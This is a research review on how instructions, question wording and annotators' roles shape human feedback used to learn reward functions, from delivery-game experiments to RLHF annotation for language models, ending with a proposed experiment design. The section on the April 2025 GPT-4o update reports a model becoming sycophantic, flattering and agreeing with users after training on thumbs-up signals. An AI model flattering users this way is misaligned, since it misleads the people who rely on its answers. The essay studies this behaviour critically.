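| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best return still to come | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 43 − 44 = −2 | −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

People who judge by partial return would choose the coins 88% of the time, and people who judge by regret would choose the straight route 88% of the time. A program that assumes partial return but learns from answers based on regret has to account for people passing up the coins. It may infer that coins are bad, or that the road ahead has some reward of its own.

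Most reward-learning programs assume partial return, although the regret model describes people's choices better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people in the same delivery game. The regret model assigned a typical probability of about 57% to the answers people chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. They suggested that designers might nudge people to follow whichever model the designers wanted, and the 2026 paper tests that suggestion.

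### Ten comparisons with a control group

In every experiment, participants first learned how the delivery game worked and how many points everything in it was worth. They drove the van on practice maps and then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a quiz about the game, and anyone who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep (−50 points) to one in which it did not.

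They then tested whether each group's answers fitted the target rule better than the control group's did, and whether a program that assumed this rule learned a better reward function from those answers. For the second test, they divided the answers into training sets of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each set, and calculated the best policy under that function. They counted a policy as near-optimal if its score under the true rewards was more than 90% of the way from random driving to perfect driving.

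The table shows the share of answers that the target rule predicts correctly when applied without any randomness.

| What changed | Target rule | People (steered, control) | Control answers that match | Steered answers that match | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
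| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, random game | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
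| Question, random game | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

### Numbers on the screen

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and the control group saw only the clips. All participants answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", without being told to use the numbers. All three groups had already seen both numbers during practice, so they differed only in what they saw while comparing clips. Showing either number strongly shifted participants' answers towards agreement with it (p < 0.01 for both).

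Both steered groups' answers also led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's, although the partial-return group had no advantage with the largest training sets. A designer could not use this method in practice, because the program needs the true rewards to calculate the numbers, and if it had them there would be nothing to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

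The improvement in the learned rewards, at least for the partial-return group, may also partly reflect which clips people saw. The group sizes in the table are for a first stage of data collection. A second stage added 25 people to the partial-return group, 22 to the regret group and only 8 to the control group. These people judged pairs in which one clip ended early because the van had reached the destination or a sheep. Such pairs make up 46% of the partial-return group's answers, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. The researchers collected them because a program that assumes partial return learns poorly without them.

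### Teaching people a rule

A designer can teach people a rule without knowing the rewards in the target task, if they can practise on another task. The second experiment tested the easier case, in which people practised and answered in the same game. Participants learned to calculate either the partial return, called the "score so far", or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips with the same starting point exactly as regret does. They practised on 18 pairs, receiving corrections on the last 12, and then each compared 50 pairs. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs.

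The experiment also changed the question people were asked. Those trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment mainly tests whether people can follow an explicit instruction. They could, even when they doubted it. When asked how often they agreed that their rule favoured the better path, people trained on partial return answered 4.2 out of 7 on average, and people trained on regret answered 6.3.

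Both shifts were significant (p < 0.01), but the tests treat every comparison as independent, although each person made 50. For regret, the gap is about three answers in 50, which two or three unusual people in a group of ten could produce. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Training on regret may have helped people understand the game, but the groups left after such uneven exclusions may not be comparable. The rule about sheep also removed people based on their answers, which the experiment was measuring.

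The program that assumed regret learned better rewards from people trained on regret. But the program that assumed partial return did worse with people trained on partial return than with the control group, even though the trained people's answers fitted its assumption much better.

### Why better answers taught a worse goal

Suppose a program adds 2 to every reward in the delivery game, so that each ordinary move earns 1 point instead of losing 1. In the example with the coins, both clips last three moves, so both partial returns rise by 6, from −1 and −3 to 5 and 3. The difference is still 2, so the model predicts the same answers. But because each ordinary move now earns a point, the van does best by driving forever and never delivering anything.

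The program cannot learn which of these reward functions is right from comparisons between clips of equal length, however many it receives. It needs pairs in which one clip ends early. If a van arrives after one move, the extra 2 points per move raise that clip's return by 2 and a three-move clip's return by 6, so the two reward functions predict different answers. Comparisons based on regret do not have this problem, because a change that makes it worthwhile to avoid the destination also changes which moves count as mistakes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind are enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies.

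In the first experiment, the researchers chose many pairs with an early ending. In the second, they generated most clips from random moves, as a designer might, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had one clip that ended early. To check whether this mattered, they added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the true rewards. With these pairs added, the program that assumed partial return produced near-optimal driving more often for every group and every size of training set.

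This explains why that program struggled in general, but not fully why training made things worse, since the control group had judged the same pairs. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely reason. It examines what happens when people answer by regret and the program assumes partial return. The program then learns the advantage of each move over perfect play, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), and treats it as a reward. The best move in every state has an advantage of 0, and all others are negative. In the delivery example, each move straight ahead gets 0, while the moves in the clip with the coins add up to −2. An agent that maximises these numbers drives well, although they are not the rewards people had in mind.

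People lean towards regret when nobody instructs them, so the control group's answers probably contained some of this information about where a path was leading. Training people to look only at the score so far would have removed it. This could also explain why, in the same experiment, the program that assumed partial return did best on answers from people trained on *regret*, at least with larger training sets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not tested it. Learning the advantage is not a dependable solution either, because if the program's estimates are slightly too high throughout, the van can again earn more by never arriving.

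### A rule learned in one game and used in another

The third experiment is closer to what a designer would have to do. Nobody can correct people's practice answers in a task whose rewards are unknown, so the training has to use a different task. Participants learned their rule in the delivery game. They then learned a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids and gold, and compared clips from that game.

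Training on partial return carried over (p < 0.01), but training on regret made no difference. The researchers suspect fatigue. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, and rated themselves as less able to apply their rule (4.6 against 6.0 out of 7). But they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), so they can't have been very tired. A simpler explanation is that training on regret had less room to improve people's answers, because the control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time.

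The learned rewards improved in both cases. The researchers had hoped for this with partial return, but it is puzzling with regret, because the answers were no closer to the rule than the control group's.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes much less effort than training people. In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and to encourage regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They chose these wordings by voting among themselves. They excluded 33 of the 60 participants, mostly because the game was hard to understand.

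The question about immediate outcomes moved answers modestly towards partial return (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no detectable effect. The paper's summary of results reports a slight rise in answers matching regret, but the figures in its appendix show a slight fall. The learned rewards were better with both questions.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good gamble far from the destination but a bad one close to it, so regret and change in expected return can now favour different clips. To encourage people to judge by change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither this question nor the one about decision-making moved answers significantly towards the rule it was meant to encourage, and the "start with" question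 moved them significantly towards regret instead. With that question, the program that assumed change in expected return still learned better rewards. With the question about decision-making, results were better than the control group's for large training sets and the same or worse for small ones.

So a designer can't tell from a question's wording alone which rule people will follow. "Start with" may have made people think of the path as a first decision and judge it as one. Anyone who wants to use such a question has to test it on people in a task where the right answers are known.

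### Conformity and better rewards

The learned reward improved in eight of the ten comparisons, although the share of matching answers fell slightly in two of those eight. In the one clear failure, the share of matching answers rose by 22 percentage points. That share is evidently a poor guide to whether the program will learn the right goal, at least in experiments of this size.

Part of the mismatch may be noise. The researchers judged the rewards by looking at graphs and did not test the differences for significance. They shuffled each group's answers into training sets in ten different ways, which smooths the curves, but in most of the experiments each group's answers came from nine or ten people, and different people might have given a different result. The paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards also contradicts its finding for partial return in the second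 experiment.

The constant added to every reward illustrates a more basic reason to expect a mismatch. When people conform to a rule, the program interprets each answer more accurately, but it doesn't gain information that the answers lack. A rule that is easy to follow may leave out the information the program most needs, so a designer has to choose the clips and the rule together.

### A route the learner cannot drive

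Because regret uses V*, it also assumes that the learner will drive perfectly after each move being scored. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one far from the edge. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But a program trained on a limited number of comparisons may steer imperfectly, so a person who chooses the cliff road because she expects perfect driving could help train a car that goes over the edge.

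In a second example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to another decision, which earns +10 if the learner gets it right and −10 if it doesn't. If the learner gets it right with probability *p*, the risky action is worth 20p − 10 on average. A person who assumes the learner always gets it right values the risky action at 10, but if the learner gets it right only 40% of the time, the action is worth −2.

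Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace perfect play in the regret formula with the policy the person imagines the trained agent will follow. In a human study, they found that people's beliefs about the agent's ability significantly affected which clips they preferred, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. This is direct evidence that framing changes how people compare behaviours, much as the virtual dog's reputation and past behaviour changed trainers' ratings.

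Their evidence about what the agent learns comes from theory and simulated answers. In the simulations, assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake. They also prove a bound for a simple case in which each clip shows one move and the answers have no randomness. If a person's estimate for one action in one state differs by δ from the estimate that would produce the best trained agent, the agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 2 lowers the return by at most 20.

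In the delivery experiments, training people on the "biggest possible final score" therefore also taught them to expect perfect driving. This did little harm in a small game that a program can solve exactly once it has a reward function. If a learner drives less well, a designer might do better to show people how it actually drives and ask them to judge with that in mind.

### People who bring their own goals

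Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they try to change how people use their reward function to form an answer, without changing the reward function itself. The design of their experiments largely kept the reward function fixed. The researchers told participants what every coin, road and sheep was worth, tested them on the rules, and discarded the data of people who scored badly. Participants had little reason to want anything in the game except points. This is a good test of whether a program can recover a known goal, but it can't show that the same methods would leave a person's own goal unchanged.

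Suppose the owner of the coffee robot compares a clip in which it crosses the rug with one in which it goes round. If asked which clip she prefers, she chooses the crossing because the coffee arrives hot, but if asked which clip reflects better decision-making, she chooses the detour. The second question may remind her of stains that would appear after the clip ended, which she has always wanted to avoid. Or it may lead her to apply a standard for sensible robots that she doesn't care about at home. A researcher can check answers in the delivery game against the points, but her kitchen has no points, and the program will fit a reward function to whichever answer she gives.

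She may not have had a settled view about the rug. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context, particularly in the value judgements that matter most for AI. In that case, the wording helps create the preference, and there is no underlying goal for it to leave unchanged. A related difficulty is that people in the bargaining experiments chose differently just because they knew an AI would learn from them.

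Training people carries a further risk when they have their own goals. In the delivery game, participants heard that some of their practice answers were wrong, and those trained on partial return then mostly followed a rule they agreed with only moderately. The corrections there were accurate because the researchers had set the rewards. If a designer corrected the owner's answers about her rug, the corrections would reflect the designer's idea of a good robot, and the program would learn that idea as if it were the owner's.

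A designer can reduce this risk by using an artificial game for practice, as in the third experiment, and by telling people what to take into account without telling them what is good. "Judge only what happens in the clip" and "consider where the robot will end up" both specify a rule for comparing clips. "Better decision-making" also prompts people to think about what a good decision-maker would do, and their views on that may differ from those they would apply to their own robot.

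## Annotators and users who give feedback to language models

In the delivery game, researchers could check people's answers against a list of points. Nobody has such a list for a language model's answers, so companies depend on people's judgments. Paid annotators compare or rate answers under written instructions. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button while doing something else, and many may not think of it as teaching.

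Recent studies show that the same person can rate the same language model answer very differently on two occasions. This happens even when the person's role stays the same, so it isn't evidence that beliefs about the role affect the feedback. There is little direct evidence on that point for language models.

### What companies tell annotators

The AI company Anthropic paid online workers to compare answers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The company explained that it largely let these workers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025).

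OpenAI chose the annotators for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. The annotators rated answers from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about them. The 19 who replied to a satisfaction survey generally enjoyed the work and appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. This contact probably gave them a better idea of what the researchers wanted than an anonymous worker would have had.

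The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of training with human feedback. It says developers write highly detailed instructions, often hire annotators through specialised companies, and can spend millions of dollars on the data. As of 2026, no open model had come with a full release of its human preference data.

Companies also use feedback from users to train models. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) says the company starts from its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach models how to apply it. A user who presses thumbs-up under a recipe may mean only that dinner turned out well, but the training process uses it as information about how ChatGPT should answer.

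### Whose opinion the question asks for

Instructions also imply whose judgement an annotator should give. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves.
- **Evidence.** Annotators report on a fact, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive.
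- **Authority.** Annotators help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population.

Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about lawyers. An annotator asked which answer "best fits company policy" rejects the joke because the policy bans jokes about professions. If asked whether most people would find it offensive, she says no. If asked whether the system should be able to produce it, she may also say no, because she thinks a chatbot that people consult about legal trouble should be more careful than a comedian. Her opinion of the joke is the same in each case, but a reward model would learn to allow the joke from her answer about offensiveness and to avoid it from the other two.

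The way designers check annotators' work can also imply a role. Coyne argues that testing annotators against the designers' own labels fits the extension role. If designers ask annotators which answer they prefer and then drop annotators who disagree with the designers, the remaining annotators will be those who share the designers' preferences or have learned to predict them. Coyne makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how much answers would differ between the roles.

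D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgements, and to content moderation, because it determines what a system may produce. They examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company chose and instructed raters. They conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards, including those for construct validity and for defining whose views the sample represents. They also find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether the systems reflect a range of views.

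The two comparisons have different implications for framing. Survey researchers try to keep instructions from influencing answers because they want to know what people think, whereas a moderator's instructions are meant to influence decisions so that two moderators treat the same post the same way. A company therefore has to say whether it wants raters' own opinions or consistent judgments before anyone can tell whether an effect of its instructions is an error. D'Alonzo and colleagues observe that raters are told in advance what counts as good behaviour, which makes it hard to present the results as a free expression of public preferences.

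### Choices that go against agreed principles

Even detailed instructions leave annotators some freedom, which Buyl and colleagues call *discretion*. To study how annotators use it, the researchers took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and two public datasets of human comparisons. For each pair of answers, they used the language model GPT-4o to label which answer, if either, each principle favoured. They counted the principles as agreeing when at least one favoured an answer and none favoured the other.

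In Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators chose against agreed principles 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators did so 14.4% of the time when they gave a general preference, 14.0% when they judged which answer was safer, and 20.0% when they judged which was more helpful.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong. The principles came from a different project, and the annotators had not been told to follow them. An annotator asked to pick the more helpful answer is also right to ignore a principle about safety. And GPT-4o may have misjudged which answers the principles favoured, as the researchers acknowledge. When they had other language models choose between the answers in Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the agreed principles 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but its choices were being compared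 with its own judgements of what the principles favoured.

The study also examined whether annotators' priorities carry over to the trained model. The researchers ranked the principles by how often each prevailed when two conflicted, then compared rankings by the share of pairs they put in opposite order. On Anthropic's data, the rankings from the reward models the researchers trained differed from the human ranking on 14% and 21% of pairs. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly higher than before training (69% and 39%).

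A change in annotators' priorities could therefore alter the reward model but have little effect on the final system. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers asked the language models to choose between two answers and did not analyse text the models wrote. The model with the 71% figure also went against agreed principles about two thirds of the time, both before and after training, so it may have been bad at choosing.

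### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves in two other datasets. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), whose participants earned £9 an hour to talk to language models and score their answers. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone scored the same model's identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

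The researchers could think of no preference that would explain such different scores for a greeting, so they attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion. But they matched only the prompt, the answer and the model, so the rest of the conversation could have differed. A cheerful greeting may be more welcome at the start of a chat than after several useless answers. The researchers also selected cases with large differences, so we can't tell from these 44 how often people contradict themselves.

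In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. The table shows how the same people rated both versions in each pair.

| Subject of the request | People | Average rating of each version | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
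|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the last two pairs. For the app, people who rated the first version higher almost exactly offset those who rated the second higher, but for the reactor, one version was rated clearly higher on average. This difference may not be an error, because the higher-rated version asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", which sounds more like sabotage than the other version's request for a plan to maximise power output with the automatic shutdown suppressed.

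Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent annotators rated harm about 13 points lower than consistent ones did, and suggest that inconsistency therefore biases the data towards permissiveness. Part of this link may come from the scale, because many of the requests were plainly dangerous, and someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, although the paper's summary also presents them as the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Removing these annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the researchers have not tested whether it would produce a better reward model.

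### A wording survey with 15 people

Ghafouri and colleagues then ran their own small survey, in which 15 people rated two pairs of differently worded but supposedly equivalent requests for harm. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one of them (p = 0.025).

The size of the shift is very uncertain because there were so few people and only two pairs. In one of the paper's examples from the survey, the request about finding weaknesses in an app, the average moved by only about one point among the 90 people in PluriHarms.

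The published figures are also hard to reconcile, and at least one is probably wrong. The standard deviation of the two shifts was 11.5, which implies they were about 26 and 10 points. Yet the paper reports that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any rating by 15 points or more. For the average to move by 26 points, those two would have had to move almost the entire length of the scale, and the other 13 by just under 15 points each in the same direction.

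The survey changed the wording of the requests people judged, but not what they believed about their job or what would happen to their ratings. It is therefore evidence that judgements of harm may depend on wording, not that they depend on the annotator's role. The experiments that reworded questions about the delivery van's paths came closer to changing the role, because they changed what people had to judge.

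### Defending a choice they did not make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the comparisons, they saw the response they had chosen on a new page and had to explain why it was better. Four of these times, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

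In 91% of the 200 swaps, the participant did not mention anything wrong when explaining the choice. One person had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's name, the morning star, to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer instead, which described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it for "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this failure *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments had found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

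The 91% figure measures how often people didn't report a swap, and some may have noticed one without saying so. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and another nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Those nine may have thought it was a software fault, or not wanted to cause trouble by mentioning it in a text box that asked for something else. The second page also showed only one response, so people had to remember the other.

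The swaps came after people had made their choices. The experiment therefore shows that a written explanation is weak evidence that someone held a particular preference, but not that the original choices were wrong or would have changed under a different role. A company that records only the first click would still have the annotator's original answer.

### Random errors in a reward model

Wu also examined how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public data, reversed a random share of them, and trained two kinds of reward model on the result, not on the 50 participants' feedback.

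In the smaller model, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% in the larger one. The share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly, a standard check, was much less sensitive to wrong labels. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model when 10% of labels were reversed.

The comparison model explains why the gap can shrink so much before the ranking suffers. If people prefer one answer with probability *p* and a share *s* of labels is reversed at random, the recorded share is

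p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

With *p* at 70%, reversing 10% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 66%, and reversing 30% lowers it to 58%. The learned gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66 and then to 0.32, but the preferred answer still scores higher until half the labels are reversed, when the data contain no information about which answer is better. As expected, Wu found that a reward model trained on such labels was no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 answers.

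Collecting more data can compensate for random errors. If 30% of labels are reversed at random, a developer needs roughly six times as many comparisons to estimate a small preference as well as with no reversals. More data can't correct for a role that pushes everyone in the same direction, as in the example of the polite and blunt answers.

Errors that concentrate on particular pairs also do more harm than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where a reward model scored the two answers most similarly, the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the clearest difference. Wu argues that annotators are most easily misled about pairs of similar quality, which would make errors on those pairs more realistic. But the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, and the human experiment did not measure how strongly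 people preferred one answer to the other.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *expanding on sycophancy* that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

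Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 in the thumbs data, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus *w* times the thumbs score, the honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below about 0.86. Above that, the model learns to flatter. A company can therefore change a model's behaviour by giving user feedback more weight, even if users press the buttons exactly as before.

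According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but good ratings from users in a trial persuaded OpenAI to release the update. The testers' instructions told them to concentrate on tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. With different instructions, they might have reported the problem more clearly, though this episode doesn't establish that either.

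It is unclear whether users rewarded flattery because they did not realise they were teaching the model. OpenAI made several changes at once, so even the contribution of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is uncertain. There was also no comparison group of users who knew that their ratings would train the model. Such users might have rewarded flattery just as often, because people can sincerely think that an answer which agrees with them is a good one. Users who choose to rate answers may also differ from those who never do.

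In the ultimatum game, people who believed they were training an AI gave up money to make it fairer. Users who saw themselves as teachers might similarly resist an answer that pleased them but set a bad example. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with this idea but does not test it.

### When everyone knows the system is learning

A direct test would randomly tell some annotators that their judgements will train a language model and tell others that they will not, then compare how the two groups judge the same answers. None of the language model studies described here did this. The bargaining experiments did vary whether participants believed their decisions would be used for training, but those participants were responding to offers of money.

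In the closely related driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, participants compared pairs of clips in which a simulated self-driving car drove either faster or more cautiously. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned them to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each of these groups, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

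The researchers recruited 259 people and removed 113 of them, mainly for failing attention checks that came after the videos. They also analysed only the answers that people were extremely confident in. Both steps could have affected the groups differently. The crash may also have made people more worried about accidents in general, rather than about this car's abilities. However, when the researchers asked what the car still needed to learn, the crash group expressed more concern about its safety in their written answers.

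All three groups read that their preferences would help to improve a self-driving car. Dandekar and colleagues chose this wording so that people would think about how a learning car might behave in similar situations, instead of just rating the clips. They assumed that people would respond differently if they saw themselves as teachers, but the study can't show whether they did because every group read the same instruction.

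## How to test whether the teacher's role changed what was learned

To find out whether a teacher's role changes what an agent learns, researchers have to assign roles at random and train an agent on each person's feedback. The Tetris experiment did both, but it could not have explained a difference if it had found one, because people teaching live in different roles may give different amounts of feedback, mean different things by it, or steer the agent into different situations. A better experiment would separate these effects by having everyone judge the same recordings.

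### The same recordings in two roles

The researchers would record Tetris programs of varying skill and select about 700 placements, roughly as many as each person judged in 2012. Every participant would judge all 700 or so placements. Half would read that their ratings will train a program, and half that their ratings will go into a report about a program. The researchers would then train a new TAMER program on each person's ratings and have it play test games with its weights frozen. Since everyone judged the same placements, any systematic difference between the two groups' programs must come from the ratings.

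The researchers can do this without lying. The report can really exist, and they can ask the critics afterwards for permission to train programs on their ratings.

In 2012, Knox and colleagues proposed a related test for their misbehaving programs, in which one fixed feedback rule would label all the recorded placements. The placements vary in their test, whereas the design described here has different people judge the same placements.

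Researchers could also combine the two ideas by recording live sessions with teachers and critics, then having new people in each role rate the placements from both. The table shows invented results, in lines cleared per game.

| | Rated by teachers | Rated by critics |
|---|---|---|
| Placements from teachers' sessions | 100 | 80 |
| Placements from critics' sessions | 120 | 100 |

A live experiment compares only teachers who rate their own sessions with critics who rate theirs. Here two effects cancel out, so both score 100 and the experiment would find no difference. Teachers' ratings lead to 20 more lines than critics' ratings on either set of placements, and placements from critics' sessions lead to 20 more lines than those from teachers' sessions, whoever rates them.

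In a test that uses recordings, the person never sees the program respond and may not feel much like a teacher, so a null result would not rule out an effect in live teaching.

### How much feedback, and what it means

If teachers rate more placements than critics, the researchers can delete some of the teachers' ratings at random until both groups have the same number, then retrain the programs. If the gap in performance disappears, the extra ratings probably caused it. The method is imperfect because people may leave a placement unrated to express approval or disapproval, and random deletion adds unrated placements that express neither.

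Showing some placements twice would help explain a difference in what the ratings mean. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that single anonymous answers can't separate lasting disagreement from noise. If half the participants call a placement good and half call it bad, they may all be guessing, or each may hold a firm opinion. When each person answers twice, guessers contradict themselves half the time, while people with firm opinions never do. Letting people answer "neither" reveals a third possibility, that they see no reason to prefer either answer. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable opinion, so the researchers should space the repeats far enough apart that people don't just remember what they said.

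If teachers contradict themselves less often than critics but rank the placements in the same order, the role has probably made them more careful. If they also rank the placements differently, the role has affected what they count as good play.

The researchers should then train a different kind of learner on the same ratings. One like Loftin and colleagues' would work well because it uses the silences that TAMER ignores. If the TAMER programs play equally well but those trained with the second learner do not, the role changed the feedback and TAMER masked the change. This is one of the two explanations that Knox and colleagues could not tell apart. COACH would be a poor choice because the trainer's expectations cancel out of its average update only if the program picks actions from its own current policy, and in a recording another program has picked them.

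Test scores alone may not reveal a change in the goal. Two Tetris programs can clear the same number of lines while one builds flat stacks and the other waits for long pieces. The researchers should also place the trained programs in identical positions and count how often they choose different moves.

### Instructions that differ in one respect

The two sets of instructions should have the same length, tone and description of the program, including whether it improves with practice. Both groups should see reminders equally often and with the same pictures, unlike in the first bargaining experiments, where only the training group saw a webcam. The request for feedback must also be identical, because Knox and colleagues' trainers pressed less often after its wording changed.

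After the last rating, the researchers would ask each person, "What will happen to your ratings?" and then how responsible they felt for the program's play. These questions would serve as a manipulation check. Asking them earlier would draw attention to the study's purpose.

The main analysis should keep all participants in their assigned groups, including those who answer wrongly about their instruction. One instruction may be easier to forget than the other, so dropping these people would leave groups that are no longer comparable. Keeping them means that inattention shrinks the measured effect. If the role shifts the outcome by 0.3 standard deviations among the 60% of people who take in the instruction, and has no effect on the rest, the average shift is 0.18. A pilot study can show whether the instruction needs to be clearer before the researchers pay for the full experiment.

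### How many people

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. With *d* = 0.3, the formula gives about 174. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the exact figure as 176. The experiment therefore needs about 350 people, six times as many as the Tetris experiment had. If the instruction reaches only 60% of them, it needs about 485 per group.

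If most programs either succeed or fail, as in the second Tetris experiment, the share that succeed is a better outcome measure than the average number of lines cleared. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations in that share is about 15 percentage points, such as 60% versus 45%.

Collecting more ratings from each person makes that person's program more reliable, but it isn't a substitute for recruiting more people. If each person worked in both roles, the study would need only about 90 people in total, assuming a person's results in the two roles correlate at 0.5. But switching roles would reveal the study's purpose, and the effects of the first role might carry over into the second, as they seemed to when people in the bargaining experiments returned for another session.

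One person can't supply enough comparisons to train a language model, so the researchers would have to pool the answers from each role. They would then have only one reward model per role and couldn't tell how much it depends on who took part. They can estimate this by drawing many random samples of people from each group, with replacement, and training a reward model on each sample.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

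If the groups do not differ significantly, the researchers can use an *equivalence test*, as in Campbell and Gustafson's method, to check whether the difference falls inside a margin around zero. No test can show that the difference is exactly zero. In the version Lakens recommends, the researchers run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.3, they test whether the difference is above −0.3 and whether it is below 0.3. If both results are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin and the roles are equivalent for practical purposes.

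If the true difference is zero, the number of people per group needed for an 80% chance of this result is

n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.3² ≈ 191.

A study with 191 people in each group could detect a difference of 0.3 or provide evidence against one that large. If a fifth of participants might drop out, the researchers should recruit about 240 per group.

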